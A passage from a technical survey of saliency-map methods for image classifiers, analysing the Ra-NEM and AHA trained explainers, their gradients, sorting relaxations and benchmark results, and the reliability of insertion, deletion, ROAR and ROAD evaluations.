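| Gradient for the score | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |

The noise has moved B ahead of A, so the model receives only B and the reward is 0.3. Adding C would raise the output by 0.6, to 0.9. The slope of the sigmoid for C is 0.44 · 0.56, or about 0.25, so C's gradient is 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15. C's score therefore goes up even though the mask removed it. This property of the straight-through gradient is useful because one run gives information even about features the model didn't receive.

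A's gradient is negative even though adding A would also help. A is in place k + 1, so the code subtracts A's score from all the other scores, and raising A's score would lower the other features' sigmoid values. The gradient for the feature at the cut-off always equals minus the sum of the other gradients. In a photograph, a different pixel is at the cut-off in nearly every draw, so this effect is spread over many pixels.

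### When the gradient is wrong

*MuProp* (2015) describes straight-through gradients as biased but low in variance, meaning that they can be off on average but vary little between draws. It reports that an unbiased alternative did significantly better on some tasks. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) calls the straight-through method a heuristic with no unique form. In its experiments, test accuracy stayed below about 93 percent with one straight-through version in the hidden layer, but rose above 98 percent with a different gradient there. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives the sigmoid some theoretical support by showing that curves like it approximate the true gradient of a network with a certain kind of random noise.

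In the running example, the bias is large enough to change the direction of training. When all three features start with equal scores, the exact gradient of the reward, averaged over all possible noise and over k = 1 and k = 2, slightly raises A's score relative to B's and C's. The straight-through gradient in the published code, under the same straight-line assumption as in the table, lowers A's relative score. Training would therefore start by moving away from the ranking A, B, C, which has the largest insertion area.

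Even with an exact gradient, training can end at the wrong ranking. If B and C have equal scores and A's score is more than about 0.33 below theirs, the exact gradient lowers A further. Training ends with A in last place, where the insertion scores add up to 2.2, compared with 2.3 for a better ranking. Swapping two neighbouring features never improves the ranking with A last, so small steps cannot find the better one. Møller and colleagues show that the best ranking for insertion is right at every size if the best sets are nested, but their result doesn't guarantee that training will find that ranking.

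### Why k has to be random

If we always trained with k = 2 in the running example, the explainer would learn to keep B and C, and the reward would be the same whichever it ranked first. Like L2X, it would learn only a set of features, even though it outputs a number for each one.

When k is random, the order of the features matters because each value of k puts the cut-off at a different place in the ranking. With three features, the reward for k = 1 depends on which feature comes first, and the reward for k = 2 depends on which comes last. To get a high average reward, the explainer has to learn one order that works for both. Swapping two neighbouring features changes the reward only when the cut-off falls between them.

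In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) apply an earlier form of the same idea to autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, they draw a random cut-off and drop every number after it, so the network learns to put the most useful information at the front of the list. If the cut-off is always at the end, the order of the numbers doesn't matter, as in an ordinary autoencoder. To get a complete order, every possible cut-off must have some chance of occurring.

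Rippel and colleagues prove that no compromise is necessary for a simple autoencoder with a linear decoder. With a random cut-off and one further constraint, the result matches principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the data vary most and sorts them by importance. The best list of five numbers then contains the best list of four. This is possible because the autoencoder learns what each number represents. Ra-NEM ranks pixels that already exist, so if the best sets of different sizes are not nested, it can only find a compromise.

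The way Ra-NEM draws k also affects which parts of the ranking get the most training. For each image, it divides the range from 1 to 50,176 into six equal parts and draws one value of k from each, according to the paper's appendix. Only the lowest part, which covers about 8,400 values, can produce a small mask, and the chance that it gives a k of 500 or less is about 6 percent. Over the whole training run, about 6,000 of 600,000 masks are this small. The top one percent of pixels, where a user is likely to look first, therefore gets about one percent of the training masks. Drawing small values more often would be easy, but the explainer would no longer be optimising the standard insertion area.

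### Rewarding what the mask keeps

Møller and colleagues present Ra-NEM as optimising both the insertion and deletion curves, but their code always keeps the top k pixels in the image. The three replacements fill in the remaining pixels differently, but the reward is high only if the kept pixels are enough for the prediction. Ra-NEM is therefore trained on the preservation game with masks of random size, and no training step removes the most important pixels to test whether the output falls.

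The printed formula for deletion removes the top-ranked features last, so it also measures retention. *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* distinguishes this test, in which a large area is good, from the standard deletion test.

Even so, the evaluation probably used the standard test, which removes the most important pixels first. On ResNet50, Møller and colleagues report a difference of 0.568 between RISE's insertion and deletion areas, close to the 0.62 that follows from the original RISE paper, which used that test. If the evaluation used it too, half of the evaluation tests something Ra-NEM was not trained for.

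### How accurate are six values of k?

Møller and colleagues also give a bound on the error from estimating the insertion area with n random points on the curve. The bound applies to one image with fixed scores. The printed version says that the probability of an error larger than t is at most

2 · exp(−2nt² / ((1 − f) · (b − a)))

where a and b are the lowest and highest values on the curve, and f = (n − 1) / N for a curve with N points. The factor 1 − f takes into account that the sample never contains the same point twice. As n approaches N, the sample includes nearly the whole curve and the error all but disappears.

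The printed formula is wrong because it doesn't square the range b − a. The result comes from *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement* (Serfling, 1974). *Exponential Bounds for the Hypergeometric Distribution* (Greene and Wellner, 2015) and *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) both restate it with (b − a)². The square is also needed for the units to cancel. If we measured the output in percent, t and b − a would both become 100 times larger, but the exponent should stay the same.

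Despite the mistake, the printed bound holds for probabilities. Their range is at most 1, and squaring it cannot make it larger, so the bound is only weaker than necessary. For outputs with a range above 1, such as class scores before softmax, the printed bound is tighter than justified. Møller and colleagues add that the proof doesn't require a bounded output, which makes the missing square more important.

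With a range of 1, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires about 185 points. With six points, the bound guarantees only that the error is below 0.55, which barely narrows down a number between 0 and 1.

Dividing the range into six parts helps considerably. If the curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, the error within each part cannot exceed the rise in that part. These rises add up to 1, so the error in the average is always at most 1/6, or about 0.17. This guarantee would not hold for the procedure described in the paper's main text, which draws six values with replacement.

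Training doesn't need an accurate area for every image, because the estimate is right on average. Errors in individual steps largely cancel out over many steps, as they do when a network learns from small random batches of data. But averaging doesn't remove the bias of the straight-through gradient.

Møller and colleagues tested how the number of k values per image affects the result on ResNet50, which they scored as the insertion area minus the deletion area.

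| Values of k per image | Score | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 252 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 310 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 463 |
| 6 | 0.607 | 700 |
| 8 | 0.617 | 967 |

More values help, but the gains get smaller. The explainer with eight values was also trained on eight times as many masks, so the improvement could come from more accurate steps or just from more training. Training the one-value version for eight times as long would distinguish between the two explanations.

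### Results on four classifiers

The main experiment used four classifiers trained on ImageNet. Three of them, ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16, are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and the fourth, ViT, is a vision transformer. For each classifier, Møller and colleagues trained an explainer on 10,000 images in ten passes and tested it on 1,000 others. They replaced pixels with blur for the insertion curve and with zeros for the deletion curve. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for Ra-NEM and the three methods with the next highest averages.

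| Target model | Ra-NEM | Information bottleneck | NEMt | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.311 | 0.440 | 0.253 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.532 |
| ViT | 0.506 | not tested | 0.443 | 0.336 |
| Mean | 0.494 | 0.455 | 0.423 | 0.422 |

The information bottleneck's mean covers only the three convolutional networks. Ra-NEM's mean on those three is 0.490, so its lead over the information bottleneck is slightly smaller than the bottom row suggests.

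NEMt is the most informative comparison for Ra-NEM because their explainers have the same trainable design and number of weights. Ra-NEM scored higher on all four classifiers, which suggests that training with random top-k masks gives a better ranking than sorting a mask trained to select a set. But NEMt's shorter training time suggests that it was trained on only one mask per image at each step, which may explain some of the difference.

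Ra-NEM's lead is less secure than its first-place rankings suggest. Its advantages over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients (which scored 0.456) on ViT were not significant at the paper's 0.001 level. On ConvNeXt, it was significantly ahead of every other method. The paper's text gives its lead over NEMt there as 0.095, but the scores in the table differ by only 0.028.

Results also vary between training runs. Five repetitions on ResNet50 with the same settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results. Their average of 0.591 is still above RISE's 0.568, but a lucky run may have inflated the lead in the main results.

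On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, behind RISE, the information bottleneck, Grad-CAM++ (which uses gradients at a late layer of the network) and extremal perturbations. These four methods all produce smooth maps, which Møller and colleagues suggest suit some convolutional networks. They think a more important reason for the result is that Ra-NEM predicts a ranking without checking it on the image at hand, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area. In two of its worst cases, the explainer for VGG16 confused the foreground with the background. RISE is less prone to such errors because it runs the target model thousands of times on each new picture.

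### Other tests

Ra-NEM also did well on a test that only removes pixels. The minimal deletion set is the share of the image that must be removed, starting with the most important pixels, before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, the set was 16.8 percent of the image for Ra-NEM, 24.2 percent for RISE and 31.3 percent for Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2, 43.8 and 53.2 percent. These large differences show that a ranking trained to preserve the prediction can also be good at finding the pixels whose removal changes it. But the comparison covered only these three methods, and removed pixels were replaced with zeros, one of the three replacements used to train Ra-NEM.

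The choice of replacement affects the size of the lead. In a separate test on ConvNeXt, Møller and colleagues used the same replacement for both curves:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM is first in every row, but its lead over RISE falls from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Møller and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods is stable. This is true within the table, but the order differs in the main experiment, where Integrated Gradients beat RISE on ConvNeXt by 0.332 to 0.253. The replacement used during training made less difference. Explainers trained with only blur, only noise or only zeros scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464, and training with all three scored 0.468.

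Two further tests used 100 images each. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better. Ra-NEM had the best mean, at 0.152, followed by the information bottleneck at 0.189. On the three convolutional networks that both methods cover, Ra-NEM's mean was 0.184, so the difference almost disappears. A low score doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score.

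The randomisation test compares maps from before and after scrambling the target model's weights. A rank correlation near 0 means the map depends on what the model has learned. Ra-NEM's mean was 0.051, but the individual values ranged from −0.096 on ConvNeXt to 0.182 on VGG16 and partly cancelled out. The test is also easy for this kind of explainer to pass. Ra-NEM takes the target model's internal values as input, and scrambling the weights makes those values unlike any it was trained on, so its maps would probably change even if they were poor to begin with.

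Ra-NEM's comparison with FORgrad is hard to interpret. FORgrad improves gradient-based maps by filtering out rapid variations between neighbouring pixels. The comparison table is labelled ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores for the three gradient methods are averages over all four classifiers. Integrated Gradients, for example, is listed at 0.374 without the filter, but its ResNet50 score is 0.397. With the filter it is listed at 0.407, and Ra-NEM at 0.607. Ra-NEM's average over the four classifiers, 0.494, is still higher than any of the filtered scores, so the table may exaggerate its lead without changing which method scores highest.

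### Speed and limits

Once trained, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE and 0.24 seconds for the information bottleneck. Training takes between 12 and 16 minutes, depending on the classifier. For ResNet50, RISE could explain about 76 images in that time, so Ra-NEM saves time only on larger sets of images. However, Ra-NEM needs a new explainer for each target model and access to the model's internal values and gradients, while RISE needs only the outputs.

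Møller and colleagues acknowledge that only the order of Ra-NEM's scores is meaningful. This limit follows from the training objective. A larger gap between two scores makes their order more reliable under the Gumbel noise, but once the order is practically certain, widening the gap further doesn't change the reward. The final maps also rescale each image's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a pixel with 0.8 in one image may matter less to the model than a pixel with 0.4 in another.

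All the experiments use photographs. Møller and colleagues expect binary masks to make the method easier to apply to text and graphs, but they leave this to future work. A sentence of 20 words has only 20 values of k, so the explainer could train on the entire insertion curve without sampling, and an exact search could show how close its rankings come to the best ones.

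## How can the sorting step itself be made trainable?

Ra-NEM runs the target model on images with binary masks and trains through them with a heuristic gradient, which isn't exact. Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which Schinagl and colleagues published in April 2026, also trains a second network to rank pixels in one pass, but it softens the sorting so that a small change in a score changes the mask slightly. AHA's gradient is therefore exact, but for images in which some regions are only partly faded.

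Trainable versions of the insertion and deletion curves are older than both 2026 methods, though both papers present direct optimisation of the curves as new. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, used such versions to fine-tune the target model so that standard methods such as LIME would explain it better, whereas AHA leaves the target model unchanged and trains only the explainer. The October paper by Møller and colleagues doesn't mention AHA in its main text.

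### A soft cut-off

A top-k mask jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and is flat everywhere else, which leaves the optimiser without a useful slope. Yoshikawa and Iwata replace the jump with a sigmoid:

mask value = sigmoid(T · (score − cut-off))

The cut-off lies halfway between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th highest scores, and T sets how steep the curve is. As T grows, the mask approaches an ordinary binary mask.

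AHA softens the whole order instead of one cut-off at a time. It uses Gumbel-Sinkhorn, a method from Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*. For K regions of an image, the procedure is:

1. Set up K evenly spaced target positions, one for each rank, with the highest position for first place.
2. Make a table with a row for each rank and a column for each region. Each entry is exp((noise − distance) / τ), where the distance is between the region's score and the rank's target position, the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature.
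3. Divide every row by its total, then every column by its total. Repeat this 30 times.
4. Add up the first k rows. The result is a soft top-k mask, with one value per region.

After the third step, every row and column adds up to about 1, so the table is a soft permutation. An ordinary permutation has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. In the soft version, a column shows how a region is spread over the ranks, and a row shows which regions share a rank.

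Mena and colleagues prove that the soft permutation maximises the fit between regions and ranks plus τ times the entropy of the table. The entropy term rewards uncertainty, as it does in a soft mask. As τ approaches 0, the table approaches the ordinary permutation with the best fit.

Sampling is less exact here than in Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM adds Gumbel noise to the scores, which gives exact draws from a known distribution over orders, whereas this method adds separate noise for every combination of region and rank. An exact draw from the distribution that Mena and colleagues start from would need separate noise for each of the K! permutations of the K regions. They describe the noise used here, which takes less computation, as heuristic. It still lets training try different orders, and it breaks ties.

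### Three scores at two temperatures

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the target positions are 1, 0.5 and 0. If we ignore the noise and measure distance as the squared difference, their distances from first place, at 1, are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81.

At a temperature of 0.5, the entries in the first row are exp(−0.02), exp(−0.08) and exp(−1.62), or 0.98, 0.92 and 0.20. They add up to 2.10, so dividing by the total gives 0.47, 0.44 and 0.09. The same calculation for the other two rows puts 0.32 and 0.14 in A's column. That column then adds up to only 0.92, so the next step raises its entries slightly, and the rows no longer add up to 1. The corrections shrink each round, and the table converges to the values below. The lower half shows the result for a temperature of 0.05.

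| Temperature | Rank | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At the higher temperature, the top-2 mask is 0.84, 0.80 and 0.36, so more than a third of C remains visible. At the lower temperature it is 1, 1 and 0, which is an ordinary binary mask. The top-1 mask still mixes A and B, because their scores are close.

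The temperature can also be too low. At 0.005, A would hold more than 0.9999 of first place, and a small change in the scores would again have almost no effect. Mena and colleagues warn of this, and also that a high temperature gives tables too far from any real permutation to be useful.

The masks depend on the temperature relative to the gaps between scores. In this example, scores of 9, 8 and 1 at a temperature of 0.5 give the same masks as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at 0.05. An explainer that can spread its scores freely can therefore sharpen its masks. This may be why the temperature made so little difference when Schinagl and colleagues varied it. On correctly classified images, the insertion area minus the deletion area was between 0.703 and 0.715 for all four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.

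The simpler sigmoid often works as well as the soft permutation. With T = 20, it gives the three scores the same masks, to two decimal places, as the soft permutation at 0.05. With T = 2, its top-1 mask is 0.52, 0.48 and 0.18, which adds up to 1.18, while the soft permutation's top-1 mask at 0.5 adds up to exactly 1. This makes the soft permutation better suited to a curve that should show the output at a given number of features. But the soft permutation needs a table of K² entries, and Schinagl and colleagues don't report whether it leads to better explanations than a sigmoid would.

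### Training on both curves

AHA uses each soft mask in two ways. For insertion, the mask controls how much of the original image appears over the replacement. For deletion, it controls how much of the replacement covers the original. The explainer then minimises

soft deletion area − soft insertion area + 0.0025 · penalty on isolated peaks

where the two areas have equal weight. The deletion term rewards the explainer for finding features whose removal lowers the output, which Ra-NEM's training never tests. For a photograph with two sheep, it gives the explainer a reason to rank both animals highly, even if one is enough to preserve the prediction.

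Training on both curves also prevents the explainer from improving its objective by dimming the whole image evenly. If all features have the same score and both curves use the same replacement, insertion and deletion produce the same faded images in opposite orders, so the areas under the two curves almost cancel.

In a related argument, Schinagl and colleagues argue that the objective discourages diffuse maps even though the curves depend only on the order of the scores. Nearly tied scores give masks that weakly change the whole image, which flattens both curves, while clearly separated scores give decisive masks and steeper curves. Training therefore affects the gaps between scores only until the masks are decisive, so these gaps, like Ra-NEM's, don't measure effects on the output.

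### Regions instead of pixels

A soft permutation of all 50,176 pixels in a photograph would need a table with about 2.5 billion entries. Some other soft sorting methods need less. *Diffsurv* (2023), which applies soft sorting to survival times, describes sorting networks whose size grows roughly with n · log²n instead of n². Cost is not the only obstacle, though. Schinagl and colleagues expect that an explainer trained on single pixels would learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the target model, much as Fong and Vedaldi's first masks did. They take four precautions:

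- They divide the image into a grid and rank the average score of each region. The finest grid has 28 by 28 regions of 8 by 8 pixels.
- They draw a new grid size between 7 and 28 for every training step and shift the grid by a random amount, so that the explainer can't adapt to fixed borders.
- They use only 16 evenly spaced points on each curve, so several regions change at once.
- They penalise differences between the map and a smoothed copy of it, which discourages isolated pixels with high scores.

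The random grid helped only slightly, scoring 0.715 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.710 for a fixed 28 by 28 grid and 0.671 for a fixed 7 by 7 grid. Schinagl and colleagues don't report a version without the smoothing penalty or one trained on single pixels, so the size of the problem these precautions address is unknown.

The 16 points also limit how finely training can order the regions. Neighbouring points are about 6 percent of the image apart. Swapping two regions that both lie between the same two points changes the loss only through the soft edges of the masks. Ra-NEM avoids these fixed gaps by using random values of k. Adding points improved the results, but only marginally beyond 16.

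### Results on 50,000 images

Schinagl and colleagues trained the explainer for one pass over the ImageNet training images and tested it on all 50,000 validation images. They averaged every score over three replacements (black, grey and blur), using the same replacement for both curves each time. The table shows the results for the class predicted by ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. TIS runs the transformer on samples of the image patches.

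| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |

In one pass, AHA does slightly better than TIS on deletion but worse on insertion and on the difference between the two. It matches the insertion area of Metric-Driven Attributions, the search by Walker and colleagues, in about a thousandth of the time. On ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, one-pass AHA again trails TIS on the difference, scoring 0.418 against 0.439, but three refinement steps raise its score to 0.482.

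One-pass AHA also did better than the search on the 5,000 images and settings that Walker and colleagues had chosen. Its insertion area was 0.862, compared with 0.856 for the search, and its deletion area was 0.147, compared with 0.232. This is surprising because a search would be expected to beat a network that only predicts the ranking. Schinagl and colleagues attribute AHA's strength to its pixel-level maps, which can follow the edge of an object, while methods that score patches have to include or exclude whole squares. The search may also have missed better orders because it is greedy.

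AHA's tables include only one method that searches for an order, Metric-Driven Attributions, and leave out the greedy region search from *Less is More*. In July 2026, Gu, Wang and colleagues wrote in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that search-based methods lead on insertion and deletion.

For ConvNeXt, the tables contain only Grad-CAM and closely related methods. One-pass AHA had a much better deletion area than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion area (0.591 against 0.627). After refinement, its insertion area was 0.608, still worse than Grad-CAM's.

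Nobody has tested AHA and Ra-NEM side by side, but their scores on ConvNeXt can be roughly compared. Each score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. AHA scored 0.479 with blur for insertion and black for deletion, and 0.416 with grey for deletion. Ra-NEM scored 0.468 with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, where zero may mean black or grey depending on how the program prepares the image. The images, the blur and perhaps the trained weights also differ, so these scores show only that neither method is far ahead.

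The methods differ more clearly in how much computation training takes. Training AHA for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, while training Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. If AHA uses 16 masked images for each curve, one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would use about 38 million masked images, compared with 600,000 for Ra-NEM.

Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA saves time over Metric-Driven Attributions after about 1,200 explanations and over TIS after about 14,000. These numbers are based on elapsed hours, and counting the hours of all four GPUs would make both roughly four times as large. With 8 points per curve instead of 16, training takes about 2 hours and the results are only slightly worse.

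### Refining a map for one image

Test-time refinement adjusts the trained explainer for each new image. Each step runs the explainer on the image, measures both soft curves with the target model, and updates the explainer's decoder weights to improve the curves. The noise is left out so that the result is repeatable. After a few steps, the explainer runs once more to produce the final map. Most of the improvement comes within the first three steps.

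This refinement addresses the weakness that Møller and colleagues suspect in Ra-NEM, which never checks its ranking on the image at hand. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because it optimises nearly the same quantities that the test then measures, while TIS has no such step. Judging the refined maps fairly would require other tests, but Schinagl and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on one-pass maps.

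The one-pass maps did well on ROAD. On the 5,000 images from Walker and colleagues, the difference between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first was 0.555 for AHA, 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for Metric-Driven Attributions. AHA's lead over TIS is small, but its training never used ROAD's interpolated pixels, so the result suggests that its ranking doesn't depend on quirks of black, grey or blurred regions.

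Two tests take the sizes of the scores into account. On magnitude-aligned scoring, AHA reached 0.471, close to the 0.497 of Metric-Driven Attributions, which fits its scores to the curves, and far above the 0.230 of TIS. TIS did better on the second test, in which Schinagl and colleagues multiplied each pixel by its score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. The average drop on ViT-B/16 was 11.2 percent for TIS, 15.9 percent for one-pass AHA and 12.5 percent for AHA after refinement. A map with a few very high scores can do well on the first test because it matches a steep curve, but do poorly on the second because it leaves most of the picture dark. Neither result shows that the scores measure the effects of individual regions.

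### What the explainer sees

AHA's explainer gets its image features from DINOv3, a separate vision network that learned general features without labels, rather than from the target model's internal values. A decoder turns these features and a class number into a map. Training changes only the decoder and its list of classes, while DINOv3 stays frozen. The target model influences the explainer through the training loss, but it does not run when AHA explains a new image, which takes one pass.

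The crisp outlines in AHA's maps may therefore come partly from DINOv3. The smallest region in training is 8 by 8 pixels, so deletion gives only weak guidance about finer detail. If classifiers usually rely on the object, an explainer could score well by outlining the object that matches the class, even if the target model doesn't use all of it.

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on images with hand-drawn object outlines and concluded that its maps are not an artefact of optimising the curves. With a threshold set for each map, overlap with the object was 0.667 for AHA, 0.586 for TIS and 0.702 for Metric-Driven Attributions. These scores can't resolve the concern, because an explainer that copied object shapes from DINOv3 would also score well. The Metric-Driven Attributions score is more helpful because it shows that a search on the target model can find object-shaped regions without DINOv3,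 so the shapes need not be wrong.

Transferring an explainer between models gives stronger evidence that much of the map is generic. On ViT-B/16, an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/32 explainer also beat the 0.624 that Metric-Driven Attributions reached by searching on ViT-B/16 directly. Schinagl and colleagues attribute this to accurate classifiers relying on similar evidence. That is plausible for two versions of the same design, but it also means that a high score is weak evidence that a map captures anything specific to the model under study.

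A one-pass map can miss a shortcut that refinement can reveal. In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The new model then recognised sunglasses with the circle 100 percent of the time. The explainer had been trained on the original model, and its one-pass map marked the usual features of the class. Over up to five refinement steps with the new model, the map shifted to the circle, even though the shortcut was absent from the explainer's training.

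Some examples suggest that the maps follow the classifier rather than simply outlining the main object. AHA marked the heads in a picture of impalas, and the bottle caps in a picture that the classifier wrongly labelled "can opener". However, the class number alone might lead the decoder to such parts.

Schinagl and colleagues report no randomisation test. The usual version, which scrambles the target model's weights after training, would make little sense for one-pass maps because the explainer doesn't use those weights, so the map could not change. Ra-NEM takes only the target model's internal values as input, and Møller and colleagues take its low score on this test as evidence that it doesn't simply segment the object.

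But the early layers of a classifier retain much of the image, including its edges, so Ra-NEM's decoder could learn to outline objects from those layers and still pass the test. A better test of either method would be to train a new explainer on a model with scrambled weights. If its maps still showed neat objects, the shapes could not have come from the model's learned behaviour.

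## Does a good deletion or insertion score show that a ranking is right?

Ra-NEM and AHA train on the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so the value of their rankings depends on what these areas measure. A good insertion area shows that the model retains much of its output when the chosen replacement covers everything but the top-ranked features. Users usually want to know how much the model relies on each feature in an uncovered photograph. To infer this from the insertion area, they have to assume that the model treats a partly covered photograph much as it treats a complete one.

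An area also means little without a baseline, because the range of possible areas depends on the model. In the running example, insertion areas range only from 0.67 to 0.77 over all six orders, and a random order gets 0.72 on average. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) tests uninformed maps on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A map that always puts a blob of importance in the centre had an insertion area of 0.74, equal to that of the paper's own method and better than four of the five older methods compared, probably because people tend to photograph objects in the middle of the frame. A random map had a deletion area of 0.45, better than two of the older methods. Both maps score poorly when the deletion area is subtracted from the insertion area, with 0.08 for the blob and 0 for the random map.

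### Replacement, step size and direction

An experimenter has to choose what to replace removed features with, how many to remove at each step, and whether to remove the most or least relevant ones first. The standard deletion curve starts with the most relevant. Starting with the least relevant tests the same sets of features as insertion, if both use the same replacement.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four attribution methods on a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They also tested an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. For each of 10,000 test images, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time.

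When they removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the slope of the output with respect to it, did best. With random colours, SHAP did best. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, gradient × input came last, and the edge detector was one of the two best. An edge detector ranks plain areas such as sky low, and painting these in the average colour removes little that the network uses. Deletion is also a poor test of maps that highlight outlines, because painting over an outline in one colour leaves its shape visible.

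Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement between images and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. A method's average lead over thousands of images therefore doesn't reliably predict which method has the better map for the next image. This inconsistency may not come from a flaw in the test, since one method may really be better on frogs and another on ships. The study covers one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues caution that their results show what can happen and may not apply to every model.

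Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested whether a researcher could decide which method wins by choosing the settings. They allowed only common choices: three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur), three step sizes, and maps with or without normalisation. They then searched for the combination that most favoured one of three methods over the others. The methods were KernelSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the prediction back through the network, and Saliency, which uses the size of the gradient. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better, on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays.

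| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can get the best score. The areas can be compared only within a row, because they seem to be sums over all steps rather than averages, so halving the step size roughly doubles them. Summing probably also explains much of the improvement that Wickstrøm and colleagues report for single methods, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on handwritten digits.

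On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever method the settings were meant to favour, although in one case its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3 percent to less than 1 percent. That test used only 100 photographs. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a setting that favours a particular method, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable.

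Møller and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by noting that Ra-NEM varies its replacements and uses random mask sizes. This keeps it from depending on one arbitrary setting, but doesn't show that any of the replacements reveals what the model does with a complete photograph.

### Retraining on the damaged images

When the output falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of evidence, or it may be that the altered image is unlike any the model was trained on. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to distinguish between these two causes. The experimenter computes a map for every image, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, if its accuracy is low, those pixels must have contained information about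 the class.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which may use different features from the original. Suppose that a classifier recognises sheep by their heads, and a map correctly ranks the heads first. A new network trained on headless sheep could learn to use the fleece instead. Its accuracy would stay high, so ROAR would give the map a poor score even though the map was right about the original classifier. ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, so it can't check an individual map.

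In *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem: the shape of the hole can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but a retrained network can use the position of the hole to answer correctly every time. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the map gets a poor score even though it ranked the right pixels highest.

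To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the binary masks for CIFAR-10 images. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. Another network learned to find the replaced pixels almost without error when they all had the same colour, so a retrained classifier could easily recover the mask from the modified image.

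Their solution is Remove and Debias (ROAD), which makes the holes hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to

1/6 · (sum of its four side neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of its four diagonal neighbours) + a little noise

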